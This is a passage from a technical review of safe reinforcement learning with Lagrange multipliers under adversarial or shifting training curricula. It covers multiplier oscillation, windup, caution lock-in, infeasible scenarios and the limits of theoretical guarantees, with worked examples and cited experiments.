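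With λ at 0.3, the robot takes the long route and its regret on hazard-field levels is 6, so the generator supplies those levels. The measured cost is 10, below the budget of 25, so λ falls. Once λ is below 0.2, the robot switches to the short route and its regret on hazard-field levels drops to zero. The generator then supplies open levels, where the measured cost is 5, and λ keeps falling to zero. The robot would now incur a cost of 40 in every hazard field, but the generator no longer supplies any. The cost of 40 affects λ only between the robot's change of route and the generator's response. If that interval is long enough, λ may rise above 0.2 again and the process can repeat.

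Other scores give different results. Rutherford and colleagues found that a score can favour levels with a high success rate. Such a score will tend to remove a hazardous level from training when the agent becomes more cautious, because the agent reaches the goal less often. Learnability peaks when the agent succeeds half the time, so some caution can raise a level's score and more caution can lower it again. Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved, to exclude unsolvable ones. This rule would also exclude a solvable level if a high multiplier had always kept the agent away from the goal.

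Attackers that maximise collisions push λ upwards because they find new ways to hit the agent as its policy gets safer, which keeps the measured cost high. Mei and colleagues, who used no multiplier, suggest that stronger attacks may have encouraged more conservative driving. Their cars trained against two attackers completed 75.4% of their routes in normal traffic, compared with 78.6% for cars trained against one, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

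No published experiment traces the whole loop with a multiplier included. If the loop does operate, it complicates the choice of gain. Engineers often tune a controller on the assumption that it doesn't affect the disturbances, such as wind acting on an aircraft. Here, changing the gain changes λ and therefore the sequence of scenarios. Comparing the costs of two training runs with different gains would mix the effect of the gain with the effect of the scenarios.

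### Errors in the estimate

A changing curriculum can also make the cost estimate wrong for the scenarios it is meant to describe. One source of error is the cost critic, the network that predicts future cost. At the start of an episode, the driving agent may be unable to tell whether another car will cut across. The best prediction is then the average over the training distribution, which is 15 when one scenario in ten is a cut-across. If the share rises to six in ten, the correct prediction becomes 40, but a critic fitted to older episodes will still predict about 15.

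If the algorithm uses the critic's prediction to update the multiplier, λ falls by 0.010 when it should rise by 0.015. If it uses measured costs, λ moves in the right direction, but the policy update may still rely on the outdated critic to work out which actions led to the cost. The policy would then respond late, and delay strengthened the oscillation in the linear model. The evidence for this is indirect. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor reward predictions caused the unreliable level scores in their experiments, but they did not study cost predictions.

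Episodes that end early are another source of error. Suppose a safe drive lasts 200 steps, a crash ends the episode at step 50, and each crash costs 100. If one episode in five ends in a crash, the true average cost is 20 per episode. Suppose also that 100 simulators start together, each restarts after a crash, and the algorithm updates λ as soon as 50 episodes have finished. No safe drive can finish before step 200, so about 25 of those 50 episodes will be crashes and the estimated cost will be 50.

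Averaging cost per step also overstates the change. Multiplying that average by 200 to get a per-episode estimate gives 23.5 when the true cost is 20. When attackers raise the crash rate to six in ten, the true cost is 60 but the estimate is 109. The error grows as the generator gets better at causing crashes. For costs that build up gradually, ending an episode early has the opposite effect, because it cuts off cost the agent would have incurred later. The algorithm can avoid the bias by finishing every episode it starts and weighting them all equally.

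### Cost spikes when the task changes

The closest experimental evidence comes from Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They tested eight algorithms on sequences of changing tasks, with five random seeds each and a cost limit of 25 for the safe reinforcement learning methods. The tasks changed on a fixed schedule, not adversarially, but the changes were abrupt and the safety rule stayed the same.

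In one sequence, a robotic arm closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated all three tasks. Each task lasted 2 million steps. A coffee mug stood between the arm and its goal, and the cost at each step was the mug's tilt in degrees, reaching 90 when it lay flat. Episodes lasted 500 steps and did not end when the mug fell, which rules out the bias from short episodes. A mug that falls halfway through an episode and stays down adds 22,500 to the cost. The maximum cost per episode is 45,000, so changing 1% of the scenarios could move the mean by as much as 450.

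Coursey and colleagues plotted the cost for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a safe reinforcement learning algorithm, around each switch to the button task. The cost spiked when the arm first switched from the faucet task to the button task, and again when it returned to the button task after 4 million steps on the other tasks. They interpret the second spike as catastrophic forgetting, meaning that training on the other tasks had overwritten the safe behaviour the network had learned.

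At each update, CPO searches for a better policy that stays close to the current one and keeps the estimated cost within the limit. It does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next, so accumulated error in λ cannot explain the spikes. A change of task can therefore cause a burst of violations even without that error.

Coursey and colleagues also tested PPO with a standard Lagrange multiplier and with a PID-controlled one. Neither lost its safe behaviour as drastically as CPO, but they completed only 12% and 1% of the tasks, respectively, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that rarely reaches the button may have fewer chances to knock over the mug, so these results are weak evidence that a multiplier protects against spikes.

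A change of task can also lower the cost. In another sequence, a simulated cheetah had to run under a speed limit while losing and regaining its legs. With the standard multiplier, its average total cost per visit was 1,611 with all its legs and 77 without its front leg. A cheetah that runs poorly seldom breaks the speed limit, so a lower measured cost does not necessarily mean that the policy has become more careful. Coursey and colleagues tuned the multiplier's learning rate only on the undamaged cheetah. They report rewards and costs, but not how λ changed when legs were removed or restored.

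## When does the multiplier overshoot, keep cycling or stay too high?

The linear model has so far kept the severity of the scenarios, s, constant. Once a generator changes s, the violation y = x + s − d changes with the scenarios as well as with the policy, so y' = η(1 − λ) + s'. Differentiating again and substituting the multiplier's rule gives

y'' + ηK_I·y = s''.

The left side describes the same frictionless spring as before, and the right side is the generator's push on it. Because the push is s'', a steady rise in severity disturbs the spring only when the rise starts and stops.

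The examples below use η = 1, K_I = 0.01 and a budget of 25, so the spring's natural period is still about 63 iterations. Each example starts at rest, with a severity of 5, a cost of 25 and λ at its correct value of 1.

### A sudden jump

Suppose the generator raises the severity by 20 in a single iteration. The cost goes from 25 to 45 and then follows 25 + 20 cos(0.1k), while λ follows 1 + 2 sin(0.1k) until it reaches zero:

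| Iteration | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 1 |
| 16 | 25 | 3 |
| 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 37 | 8 | 0 |
| 54 | 25 | 0 |
| 70 | 35 | 1 |
| 85 | 25 | 2 |

The correct multiplier is 1 before and after the jump, because each unit of risk still adds one unit of reward and one unit of cost. The whole rise from 1 to 3 is therefore overshoot. λ peaks when the cost is back on budget, so the cost keeps falling to 5.

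The floor holds λ at zero from iteration 37 to iteration 54, which makes the next swing in cost smaller. If λ could go negative, the cost would swing back to 45. Instead, it cycles between 15 and 35, exactly as it did with fixed scenarios, so a single jump can start a cycle that never ends in this model.

The curved reward from the earlier example would damp this cycle too. It would also raise the correct multiplier from 0.6 to 1, because the agent has to take fewer risks in harder scenarios and the remaining risks are worth more. Part of the rise in λ would then be justified.

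### A steady rise

Now suppose the severity rises by 2 per iteration. Some real curricula get harder on a fixed schedule like this. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that raises the top speed demanded of a legged robot as the number of training steps increases.

In the model, the cost follows 25 + 20 sin(0.1k) and λ follows 3 − 2 cos(0.1k), so λ climbs from 1 to 5 in half a period. It needs to exceed 1 during the rise, because the policy reduces risk by 2 units per iteration only when λ is 3, but it also overshoots 3. At iteration 31 the cost is back at 25 while λ is near 5, so a designer who watched only the cost would see nothing wrong.

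The outcome depends on when the rise ends. If it ends at iteration 63, λ is back at 1, the cost is on budget and the system comes to rest. If it ends at iteration 31, λ is 5 and, in the model, the cost would swing to 40 below the budget, or −15. A real cost can't go below zero, which it reaches 7 iterations after the rise ends. By then the policy has frozen, meaning it takes no risk that could incur a cost, and λ is 4.1. λ then falls by 0.25 per iteration and takes about 12 more iterations to return to 1.

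The cost may not recover even then. If the policy's parameters stopped changing when the cost reached zero, the cost starts to rise 19 iterations after severity stops rising. If the parameters kept moving towards caution with no visible effect, they have to move back first, and the wait is 41 iterations.

Control engineers call this kind of build-up windup. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes it in policies whose actions have a physical limit. Any action beyond the limit has the same effect as one at the limit, so training can push the policy's average action well past it.

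### A generator in step with the multiplier

A generator can also keep the cycle going by changing the severity at the right moments. Suppose the severity alternates between two values only 2 units apart, switching every 31 iterations. The first switch makes the cost swing by 2 either side of the budget. By the next switch the cost is at the opposite extreme, and the change in severity pushes it further in the same direction. Each switch adds 2 to the swing, so after five switches the cost swings by 10 either side of the budget and λ swings between 0 and 2. Beyond that, λ hits its floor and the linear equation no longer holds.

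With the curved reward, friction eventually stops the growth. The next table shows how far the cost then swings if the severity rises and falls smoothly by a small amount:

| Period of the severity cycle (iterations) | Swing in cost ÷ swing in severity |
|---|---|
| 628 | 0.02 |
| 126 | 0.36 |
| 63 | 5.1 |
| 31 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.0 |

The multiplier almost completely cancels the effect of slow changes in severity on the cost. It responds too slowly to cancel fast changes, so the cost follows the severity. When the severity varies with a period close to the loop's own, the multiplier makes the swings in cost five times as large as they would be with a fixed λ.

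The gain sets that period, so changing the gain also changes which generators are dangerous. On a fixed task, Stooke and colleagues found that raising the gain K_I reduced the period and size of the oscillations until they disappeared. But at a high gain, the weight on cost jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, and the agent earned less reward.

A generator on a fixed schedule would match the loop's period only by accident, but one that responds to the agent's failures can make the swings grow without any schedule. Suppose it raises the severity by 0.02 per iteration for each unit by which the cost exceeds the budget, and lowers it at the same rate when the cost is below. Then s' = 0.02y, and the frictionless equation becomes

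y'' − 0.02y' + 0.01y = 0.

The middle term acts as negative friction, making each swing almost twice as large as the one before. This effect is just strong enough to cancel the friction that the curved reward supplied. If the generator eased off when the agent was over budget, the term would have the opposite sign and would damp the swings.

### How a high multiplier outlasts the hard scenarios

In caution lock-in, a high multiplier keeps the policy well below its budget long after the hard scenarios are gone. The simplest cause is windup in λ itself.

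Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the generator finds scenarios the agent cannot yet handle, keeping the cost at 100 for 50 iterations. Each iteration adds an error of 75, for a total of 3,750. With a gain of 0.001, that raises λ from 0 to 3.75. The generator then moves on to easier scenarios. If the agent's cost drops to zero, each iteration removes 25 from the total, so clearing it takes 150 iterations, three times as long as it took to build up. If the cost drops only to 20, each iteration removes 5 and clearing the total takes 750 iterations. The penalty therefore takes longest to disappear when the agent uses most of its budget, as the designer wants it to.

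Behaviour can change before the multiplier returns to zero. The robot with two routes avoids the hazard field whenever λ is above 0.2. On the long route its cost is 10, so λ falls by 0.015 per iteration and takes 237 iterations to drop from 3.75 to 0.2. The robot follows the long route throughout, even if the generator removed the scenarios responsible for the penalty when λ began to fall.

A high λ also slows down learning from reward. Stooke and colleagues multiply the policy update by 1/(1 + λ) to keep a large λ from producing destructively large steps. At λ = 3.75, reward has a weight of about 21% and cost about 79%. The agent has moved to easier scenarios, but it is slow to learn how to earn reward in them.

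The asymmetry gets worse as the budget gets tighter, since the error cannot fall below −d. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case. A simulated car follows another closely and must keep a minimum gap throughout a 40-step window with a probability of at least 99.9%. The error is the required probability minus the actual one. A policy that is safe half the time adds 0.499 to the accumulated error at each update. A perfectly safe policy removes only 0.001, so it needs 499 updates to undo one of those.

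Peng and colleagues measured the consequences by starting training from five deliberately unsafe policies. The accumulated error rose quickly and the car soon became 100% safe, but the error then declined so slowly that the car remained overcautious and earned little reward. Blocking accumulation while the shortfall was large removed the problem, which is good evidence that windup had caused it. The task did not change during training, but a burst of hard scenarios would produce the same kind of large early error. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) also warns that error can accumulate rapidly when a tight constraint meets an unsafe starting policy, and replaces the running total with a weighted average.

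### When a falling multiplier is not enough

Lock-in can have causes other than windup, so waiting for λ to come down may not end it. An agent may stay cautious even at a low λ because it has little evidence that it could safely do more. An agent that stands in a corner never touches a hazard, so its experience contains no cost for λ to multiply. If it also never reaches the goal, it gets no reward that would teach it to leave.

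Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, trained agents to walk through a maze of one, two or three rooms with a cost budget of 5. Each step in a hazardous cell costs 1. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every step loses 0.01, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps, so an agent that never arrives scores −10. These are average results from the end of training in the two-room maze, over ten runs:

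| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier | −10.0 | 1.4 |
| PPO with a standard multiplier | 0.5 | 35.4 |
| SafeDQN | −4.9 | 9.0 |
| SafeDSR | 0.1 | 3.5 |

TRPO is another standard policy-training algorithm, and Girstl and colleagues developed the last two methods. The agents trained with TRPO and a PID-controlled multiplier reached the goal an average of 20 times in 500,000 training steps, compared with more than 10,000 times when the maze had no hazards. In contrast, PPO with the standard multiplier ended up at seven times its budget.

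Girstl and colleagues think that the frozen agents overcorrected and then explored too little to find the way round the hazards. They report that training the competing methods five times as long brought no significant improvement. The cost was zero, below the budget of 5, so λ should have had plenty of time to fall, which suggests that the freeze did not depend on λ alone. However, they did not report λ, and they tuned SafeDSR for the task but ran the competing methods at default settings.

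Exploration alone may not solve the problem. SafeDSR and SafeDQN both took a random action a quarter of the time, and SafeDQN still scored −4.9 in two rooms and −10 in three. Delaying the first multiplier update, so that the agent could explore before it faced a penalty, improved SafeDSR but made little difference to four methods with standard multipliers.

A cautious agent can also be stuck because it would have to violate its constraints more before it could reach a better policy. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to navigate a video-game arena under five constraints at once, such as staying out of lava and looking at a marker. The agents satisfied the constraints but failed the navigation task, although they could do both when they had only one constraint. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding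 a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes, which gave it a reason to break the other constraints for a while and satisfy them again later. Adding such a constraint might also help an agent that is stuck after an adversarial curriculum, but with more violations during training.

### Scenarios that no policy can handle

Infeasible scenarios can keep λ high even when they are only part of the mixture. Suppose the lowest possible cost in some scenarios is 100. If they make up 30% of the training distribution, they add 30 to the average cost, which exceeds the budget of 25 even if the agent incurs no cost in the other scenarios. With a gain of 0.001, λ then rises by at least 0.005 per iteration until the mixture changes.

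A smaller share of infeasible scenarios causes a problem that is harder to notice. At 20%, these scenarios use up 20 of the budget's 25 units, so the agent has to keep its average cost in all other scenarios to 6.25. The multiplier can settle at a finite value and the measured cost can equal the budget, yet the agent is far more cautious in ordinary scenarios than the designer intended.

In theory, λ has no upper limit in the first case. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes that an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives each state its own multiplier and shows that it grows towards infinity wherever no policy can meet the constraint, so a very large multiplier is a useful sign of infeasibility. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses separate multipliers and reports that reward drops out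 of the objective for infeasible starting states. Separate multipliers are meant to confine the effect of a very large multiplier to infeasible states, whereas a single λ applies the same penalty to every scenario, including the easy ones.

Roy and colleagues gave an agent the impossible constraint of never touching the ground, and after 7.5 million steps replaced it with a feasible one for another 2.5 million. The multiplier λ kept growing, the critic's errors diverged and the agent's performance collapsed. In a second version, they normalised the reward and constraint weights to sum to 1, and both λ and the critic's errors remained bounded. The experiment changed the constraint rather than the scenarios, but λ responds only to the gap between cost and budget, so scenarios that kept the cost equally far above the budget should increase λ in the same way.

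Normalising the weights prevents the collapse, but the policy can still become too cautious. If λ reaches 99 under the 1/(1 + λ) rescaling, the updates stay at a reasonable size, but reward has only 1% of the weight. To stop infeasible scenarios from driving λ up, the designer would have to filter them out or exclude them from the cost estimate that updates λ. A cap on λ limits the penalty, and *BCPPO* (2026) also stops adding to the accumulated error while λ is at its cap, so that λ can come down without first having to work off the excess error.

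### How the generator treats a frozen agent

Once the agent freezes, its poor performance becomes the generator's input, and whether this helps depends on the generator. *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* describes a widely used scheme that trains many simulated robots in parallel with one policy and moves each to harder or easier terrain based on a performance threshold. Robots that stop making progress would presumably return to easier terrain. If the policy then has a low cost, λ falls and the robots can start moving again. The curriculum in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), which also trains legged robots, draws terrain uniformly from the easiest stage up to a current maximum, so it always includes some easy terrain.

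Scores based on learnability should also help, because they drop levels that the agent never solves. A regret score instead keeps supplying levels on which the agent is too cautious, as in the earlier hazard-field example. When λ has fallen far enough for the agent to start moving, it moves on those hazardous levels, and the resulting costs can drive λ up again.

Collision-seeking attackers could be even worse, because they can hit a car that has stopped. If those collisions count as cost, driving cautiously no longer brings λ down. The designer could exclude collisions that the agent could not avoid, or restrict the generator to easy scenarios until λ comes back down. These effects follow from how the generators choose scenarios, but nobody appears to have tested them on an agent with a multiplier.

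### Multipliers after a change in costs

In a second experiment, Girstl and colleagues moved the hazards after training, which comes closer to a direct test. Their SafeDSR agent uses a successor representation to predict which situations it will pass through, and it learns the reward and cost of each situation separately. When the hazards move, the agent can in principle keep those predictions and relearn only the costs.

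The agent first trained for 500,000 steps in a maze with a diamond-shaped hazard. The researchers then replaced the diamond with a large square, or with an inverted diamond that swapped the safe and hazardous cells. They retrained the agent in three stages, updating first only its reward and cost predictors, then only λ for 100,000 steps, and finally the full model for another 100,000. After each stage, they evaluated the agent with everything frozen, including λ.

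In this experiment, λ went up by 0.01 after an episode that exceeded the budget and down by 0.01 after any other. Because the size of the violation made no difference, 50 good episodes can undo 50 bad ones, which removes the asymmetry behind windup. However, λ stops drifting when half the episodes exceed the budget, whatever the average cost. If an agent had a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others, λ would fall nine times out of ten, even with a budget of 5.

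Relearning the costs generally improved the agent's behaviour, while retraining λ had mixed effects. Girstl and colleagues plotted the agent's paths and how often it reached the goal within budget, but they did not plot λ, so it is unclear whether λ overshot. If every episode ran to the 1,000-step limit, the stage that retrained λ contained only 100 episodes, and λ could have changed by at most 1.

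The inverted diamond offers some support for the idea that cautious agents lack evidence. Some agents got worse when the researchers retrained the full model. Girstl and colleagues suggest that these agents had no useful representation of the cells they had avoided. The same retraining tended to help agents whose networks had been given random observations from the whole maze beforehand.

Legged locomotion research might provide multiplier curves under a curriculum, since it already combines constraints with changing terrain. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* trains a teacher policy on an adaptive terrain curriculum, then a student policy on a uniform terrain distribution, but the two stages also differ in other ways, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of terrain. *Constraints as Terminations for Legged Locomotion Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a four-legged robot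 on difficult terrain and enforces constraints by randomly ending episodes when the robot violates them, rather than by adjusting a penalty. *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (2026) continually matches the terrain to the current policy, but it reports success rates, not multipliers.

Roy and colleagues' experiment with an impossible constraint therefore still provides the closest known recording of λ as conditions change from hard to easy. Other locomotion papers with terrain curricula may include multiplier curves, but such a curve alone could not isolate the effect of the curriculum, because λ also oscillates when the terrain stays the same.

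## Does any theory guarantee stability while the scenarios keep changing?

When scenarios come from a fixed distribution, theory guarantees under fairly mild conditions that a correct multiplier exists and that a slow enough update leads to a policy that stays within budget. The guarantees are weaker when the distribution changes. They limit how far the total cost can exceed the total budget, provided the changes are small enough overall, but they do not show that the multiplier λ settles.

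### What holds for a fixed distribution

For each value of λ, let D(λ) be the best score any policy can achieve on the Lagrangian:

D(λ) = max over π of [J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)]

In the robot example, the short route has reward 30 and cost 40, the long route has reward 24 and cost 10, and the budget is 25. The short route scores 30 − 15λ and the long one 24 + 15λ, so D(λ) is the larger of the two. Its lowest value is 27, at λ = 0.2. A robot that takes each route half the time also earns 27, at a cost of exactly 25, and no policy within the budget earns more. The duality gap is therefore zero, meaning that the lowest value of D equals the best reward within the budget. If the robot had to commit to one route, it could earn at most 24 within the budget, leaving a gap of 3.

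*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that the gap is zero for any CMDP with bounded rewards and costs, as long as some policy keeps its cost strictly below the budget. This requirement is called Slater's condition, and the margin below the budget is the slack. The proof generalises the robot's half-and-half policy. For any two policies, there is a third whose visits to states and actions are a weighted average of theirs, so the designer can trade reward against cost smoothly. Neural-network policies leave a gap, but it can be made as small as the network's accuracy allows. A fixed mixture of scenarios counts as a single CMDP if the agent can observe which scenario it is in, because the scenario can be treated as part of the starting state.

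Even with a zero duality gap, training may not find the right λ, and the right λ may not determine what the agent does. At λ = 0.2, both routes and every mixture of them score the same, but a robot that always takes the short route exceeds the budget by 15.

The result can also fail when the constraint has to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is nonzero when the transition probabilities are uncertain, but zero without that uncertainty. This matters when the budget must hold for the worst distribution a generator could choose, rather than for the target distribution φ.

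Whether training reaches the right λ depends on the step sizes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) shrinks the step sizes of both updates over time. The ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's must go to zero, so that the policy has nearly finished adapting to each λ before λ moves again. Each series of step sizes must also have an infinite sum, so that the updates can travel any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. Under these and some technical conditions, training converges to a fixed point, which is within budget if the cost has no local minimum above the budget where the policy could get stuck.

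*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) had already used the same separation of speeds to prove convergence to a locally optimal policy. *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends that separation to a third quantity that adapts faster than λ.

Shrinking step sizes work poorly when scenarios keep changing, because the multiplier λ adapts more slowly as training continues. Suppose its step size is proportional to 1/k at iteration k. If the scenarios change at iteration 100 and λ needs 50 updates to adjust, the same adjustment at iteration 10,000 needs about 5,000 updates. A constant step size keeps λ responsive, but it violates the proof's conditions even when the scenarios are fixed.

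### How large the correct multiplier can be

Slack also limits how large the correct multiplier λ* can be. Let π* be the best policy within the budget and π₀ a policy with some slack. Because the gap is zero, D(λ*) equals J_R(π*). D(λ*) is also at least as large as the score of π₀, which is J_R(π₀) + λ* × slack. Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(π₀)) / slack.

For the robot, the long route has a slack of 15 and earns 3 less than the best policy, so λ* is at most 0.2, which is also its exact value. A designer who knows only the range of possible returns can use that range in the numerator instead of the difference. With a range of 30, λ* is at most 3 if the slack is 10 and at most 30 if the slack is 1, and there is no bound if the slack is zero.

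A generator can eliminate the slack by producing more high-cost scenarios. In the earlier example, 20% of scenarios had a minimum cost of 100. If the rest can be completed at no cost, the slack is 5 and the bound on λ is 6. Raising the share to 24% reduces the slack to 1 and raises the bound to 30. At 25% there is no slack, and the bound no longer exists. A small change in the mixture can therefore make a very large λ legitimate.

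This bound applies to the correct λ, and the λ in training can still overshoot it. But the bound can help in choosing a cap. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) caps λ at twice the bound, which leaves room for every correct value. To do the same, a designer would need to know the smallest slack that the generator will ever leave.

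*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a more recent analysis of teams of agents, also assumes that one policy satisfies all the constraints with slack. It further assumes that the learned policy is never more than a fixed amount worse than the best one for the current multipliers. An abrupt change of scenarios could undermine both assumptions by removing the slack and leaving the policy badly adapted.

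### Algorithms for environments that drift

Ding and Lavaei study CMDPs whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities change from one episode to the next, as do Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*. Both papers measure the change with a variation budget, B, which is unrelated to the cost budget d. For small state spaces, Wei and colleagues calculate B by adding up the largest change in each of reward, cost and transition probabilities over all steps and episodes.

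A scenario generator can be made to fit this definition by starting every episode in a dummy state and having the first transition draw the scenario. A change in the scenario distribution then changes only that transition and adds twice the total variation distance between the old and new distributions to B. For example, replacing 20% of the scenarios adds 0.4. But the number of states grows with the number of scenarios, and the bounds grow with it.

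Ding and Lavaei's algorithm deals with drift by forgetting. It resets the policy to uniformly random actions at regular intervals, and it estimates rewards and costs only from episodes since the last restart of its estimator. Where slack is not guaranteed, they also add dual regularisation, which pulls λ towards zero in proportion to its size:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I (estimated cost − d − ξλ))

The constant ξ sets the strength of the pull. In the earlier windup example, λ rose to 3.75 and then took 750 iterations to return to zero with the cost at 20. With ξ = 10, λ would reach only about 2.96 and return to zero in about 193 iterations.

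Dual regularisation also adds friction to the linear model of the multiplier's cycle. With η = 1, K_I = 0.01 and ξ = 2, the equation for fixed scenarios becomes

y'' + 0.02y' + 0.01y = 0.02.

The pull towards zero damps the cycle as much as the curved reward did earlier. But the cost now settles 2 above the budget, because λ holds steady only when the excess cost balances that pull. In general the excess is ξλ, so a stronger pull (a larger ξ) damps the cycle faster but leaves a larger violation. Ding and Lavaei make ξ smaller when more episodes are planned.

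The guarantees cover two quantities. Dynamic regret is the total reward lost compared with the best policy for each episode, where that policy must meet the constraint in every episode. Net violation is the total cost above budget after subtracting any underspending. These are the growth rates over M episodes for small state spaces, without the factors for the numbers of states, actions and steps:

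| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Dynamic regret | Net violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and Lavaei | B and minimum slack known | M^(2/3) B^(1/3) | M^(2/3) B^(1/3) |
| Ding and Lavaei | No slack needed; B and its share in each period known | M^(3/4) B^(1/3) | M^(3/4) B^(1/3) |
| Wei and colleagues | Slack in every episode; B known | M^(4/5) B^(1/3) | Zero for large M |
| Wei and colleagues | Slack in every episode; B unknown | M^(8/9) B^(1/3) | Zero for large M |

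Ding and Lavaei's B here also includes the total change in the best policy. When there is no slack, they can lower the regret to M^(2/3) by accepting a violation of M^(5/6).

Dividing the top row by M gives an average violation per episode proportional to (B/M)^(1/3). If B stays the same, running eight times as many episodes halves this average. If the generator keeps changing the scenarios at a constant rate, B grows in proportion to M, so the average is not guaranteed to shrink.

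Even without slack, some policy must satisfy the constraint in every episode. Ding and Lavaei also need to know in advance how much the costs and transitions will change in each period between restarts. They suggest this requirement suits energy systems with demand forecasts, or a maze where only the target moves and the constraint stays the same. No such forecast is available when a generator searches for the agent's latest weakness.

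Wei and colleagues reach zero net violation by training against a slightly stricter constraint and updating their equivalent of λ only once per block of episodes. When B is unknown, an outer algorithm tries different guesses for B and favours those that produced good rewards while meeting the constraint. "Large" in the table can mean more than 10^25 episodes. Their condition for known B requires that many for 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a slack of 1, even with the logarithmic factors left out. The algorithm may work much sooner. In their grid-world simulation, it learned quickly and kept to the constraint as the environment changed, while an algorithm for changing environments without constraints and one for fixed environments with constraints failed to do so.

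Net violation is also a weak measure, since it is zero over a full cycle of the frictionless model. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out that this kind of oscillation is possible when safe episodes can cancel out violations. Their algorithm satisfies the constraint in every episode with high probability, but it assumes a fixed CMDP and must start from a policy known to be safe. That policy may no longer be safe if the generator changes the scenarios.

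### When an adversary chooses the constraint

Some goals are out of reach for any algorithm. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, proved this with a game so simple that learning the environment is not an issue. In each round the learner chooses an action while an opponent chooses a column of the payoff table. If the columns are easy and hard scenarios, and every cost is shifted up by 1 to avoid negative values, the game looks like this:

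| | Easy scenario | Hard scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | Reward 1, cost 0 | Reward 1, cost 2 |
| Cautious action | Reward 0, cost 0 | Reward −1, cost 0 |

The long-run average cost must not exceed 1. The comparator is the best fixed mixture of actions, chosen with knowledge of how often each scenario came up. If half the scenarios were hard, always being bold would have earned 1 per round at an average cost of exactly 1.

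The opponent can stop the learner from matching that. It supplies hard scenarios until the learner has been bold in at most three quarters of all rounds so far, then supplies an equal number of easy ones, and repeats. If the learner stays above three quarters, it faces hard scenarios forever, at an average cost above 1.5. Otherwise, it has been cautious in at least a quarter of the rounds when the easy scenarios begin. By the time they end, half of all scenarios have been easy and the learner has been cautious in at least an eighth of all rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8, compared with 1 in hindsight.

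The learner acted cautiously because it had no way to predict that easy scenarios were coming. The proof covers every possible strategy, so no update rule for λ can avoid this.

The learner can still meet the constraint, though. Mannor and colleagues show that it can't also match the hindsight reward against every opponent. When half the scenarios are hard, the best reward it can guarantee is 1/2. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) avoids this impossibility by using a weaker comparator.

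Ding and Lavaei's bounds are consistent with the impossibility result because their comparator must meet the constraint in every episode. In hard scenarios, it can act boldly only half the time and gets a reward of 0, while in easy scenarios it gets 1. Its average reward is therefore 1/2, which equals the best possible guarantee.

The game also gives a reason to mix easy and hard scenarios within each batch. If every batch is half easy and half hard, a learner that is always bold stays on budget and earns 1. If the same scenarios arrive in long blocks, the learner has to treat each hard block as if it might never end.

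### Convergence between the agent and the generator

Monette and colleagues study the problem from the generator's side. Their convergence proof assumes a fixed set of levels and a fast-learning generator. It guarantees that training will at some point reach a nearly stationary policy, meaning that small changes barely improve its result against the generator's best response, but it does not guarantee that the final policy will be nearly stationary. The number of iterations may also grow with the fourth power of the precision required, so halving the error can take 16 times as many.

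Adding a cost constraint makes λ a third adapting quantity, alongside the agent and the generator. The required speeds are at least compatible, because the generator can adapt fastest, the agent more slowly and λ slowest. For each λ, the agent and generator would play a game over reward minus λ times cost, and λ would change only after the game had nearly settled. The generator's score would also have to include the cost, because the proof needs a zero-sum game, in which the generator gains exactly what the agent loses.

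The step for λ is harder to justify. With fixed scenarios, D(λ) is the maximum of a set of straight lines, one for each policy, so it is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. If a generator minimises the agent's score, D(λ) becomes a maximum over policies of a minimum over scenarios, which need not be convex. The multiplier could then settle at a local minimum that is not global, and even the best value would be right for the generator's chosen distribution rather than for φ.

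Practical generators also differ from the setting the proof covers. In most of their experiments, Monette and colleagues replace low-scoring levels with new ones during training. Their largest improvement, on the XLand-Minigrid benchmark, came from scoring levels by learnability, which does not give a zero-sum game.

### What an adversarial curriculum breaks

The drift results assume either a limit on total change that is known in advance or, in Wei and colleagues' extension, total change that stays small enough for the bound to be useful. An adversarial curriculum has no natural limit on total change because it keeps changing the scenarios as long as it finds new weaknesses.

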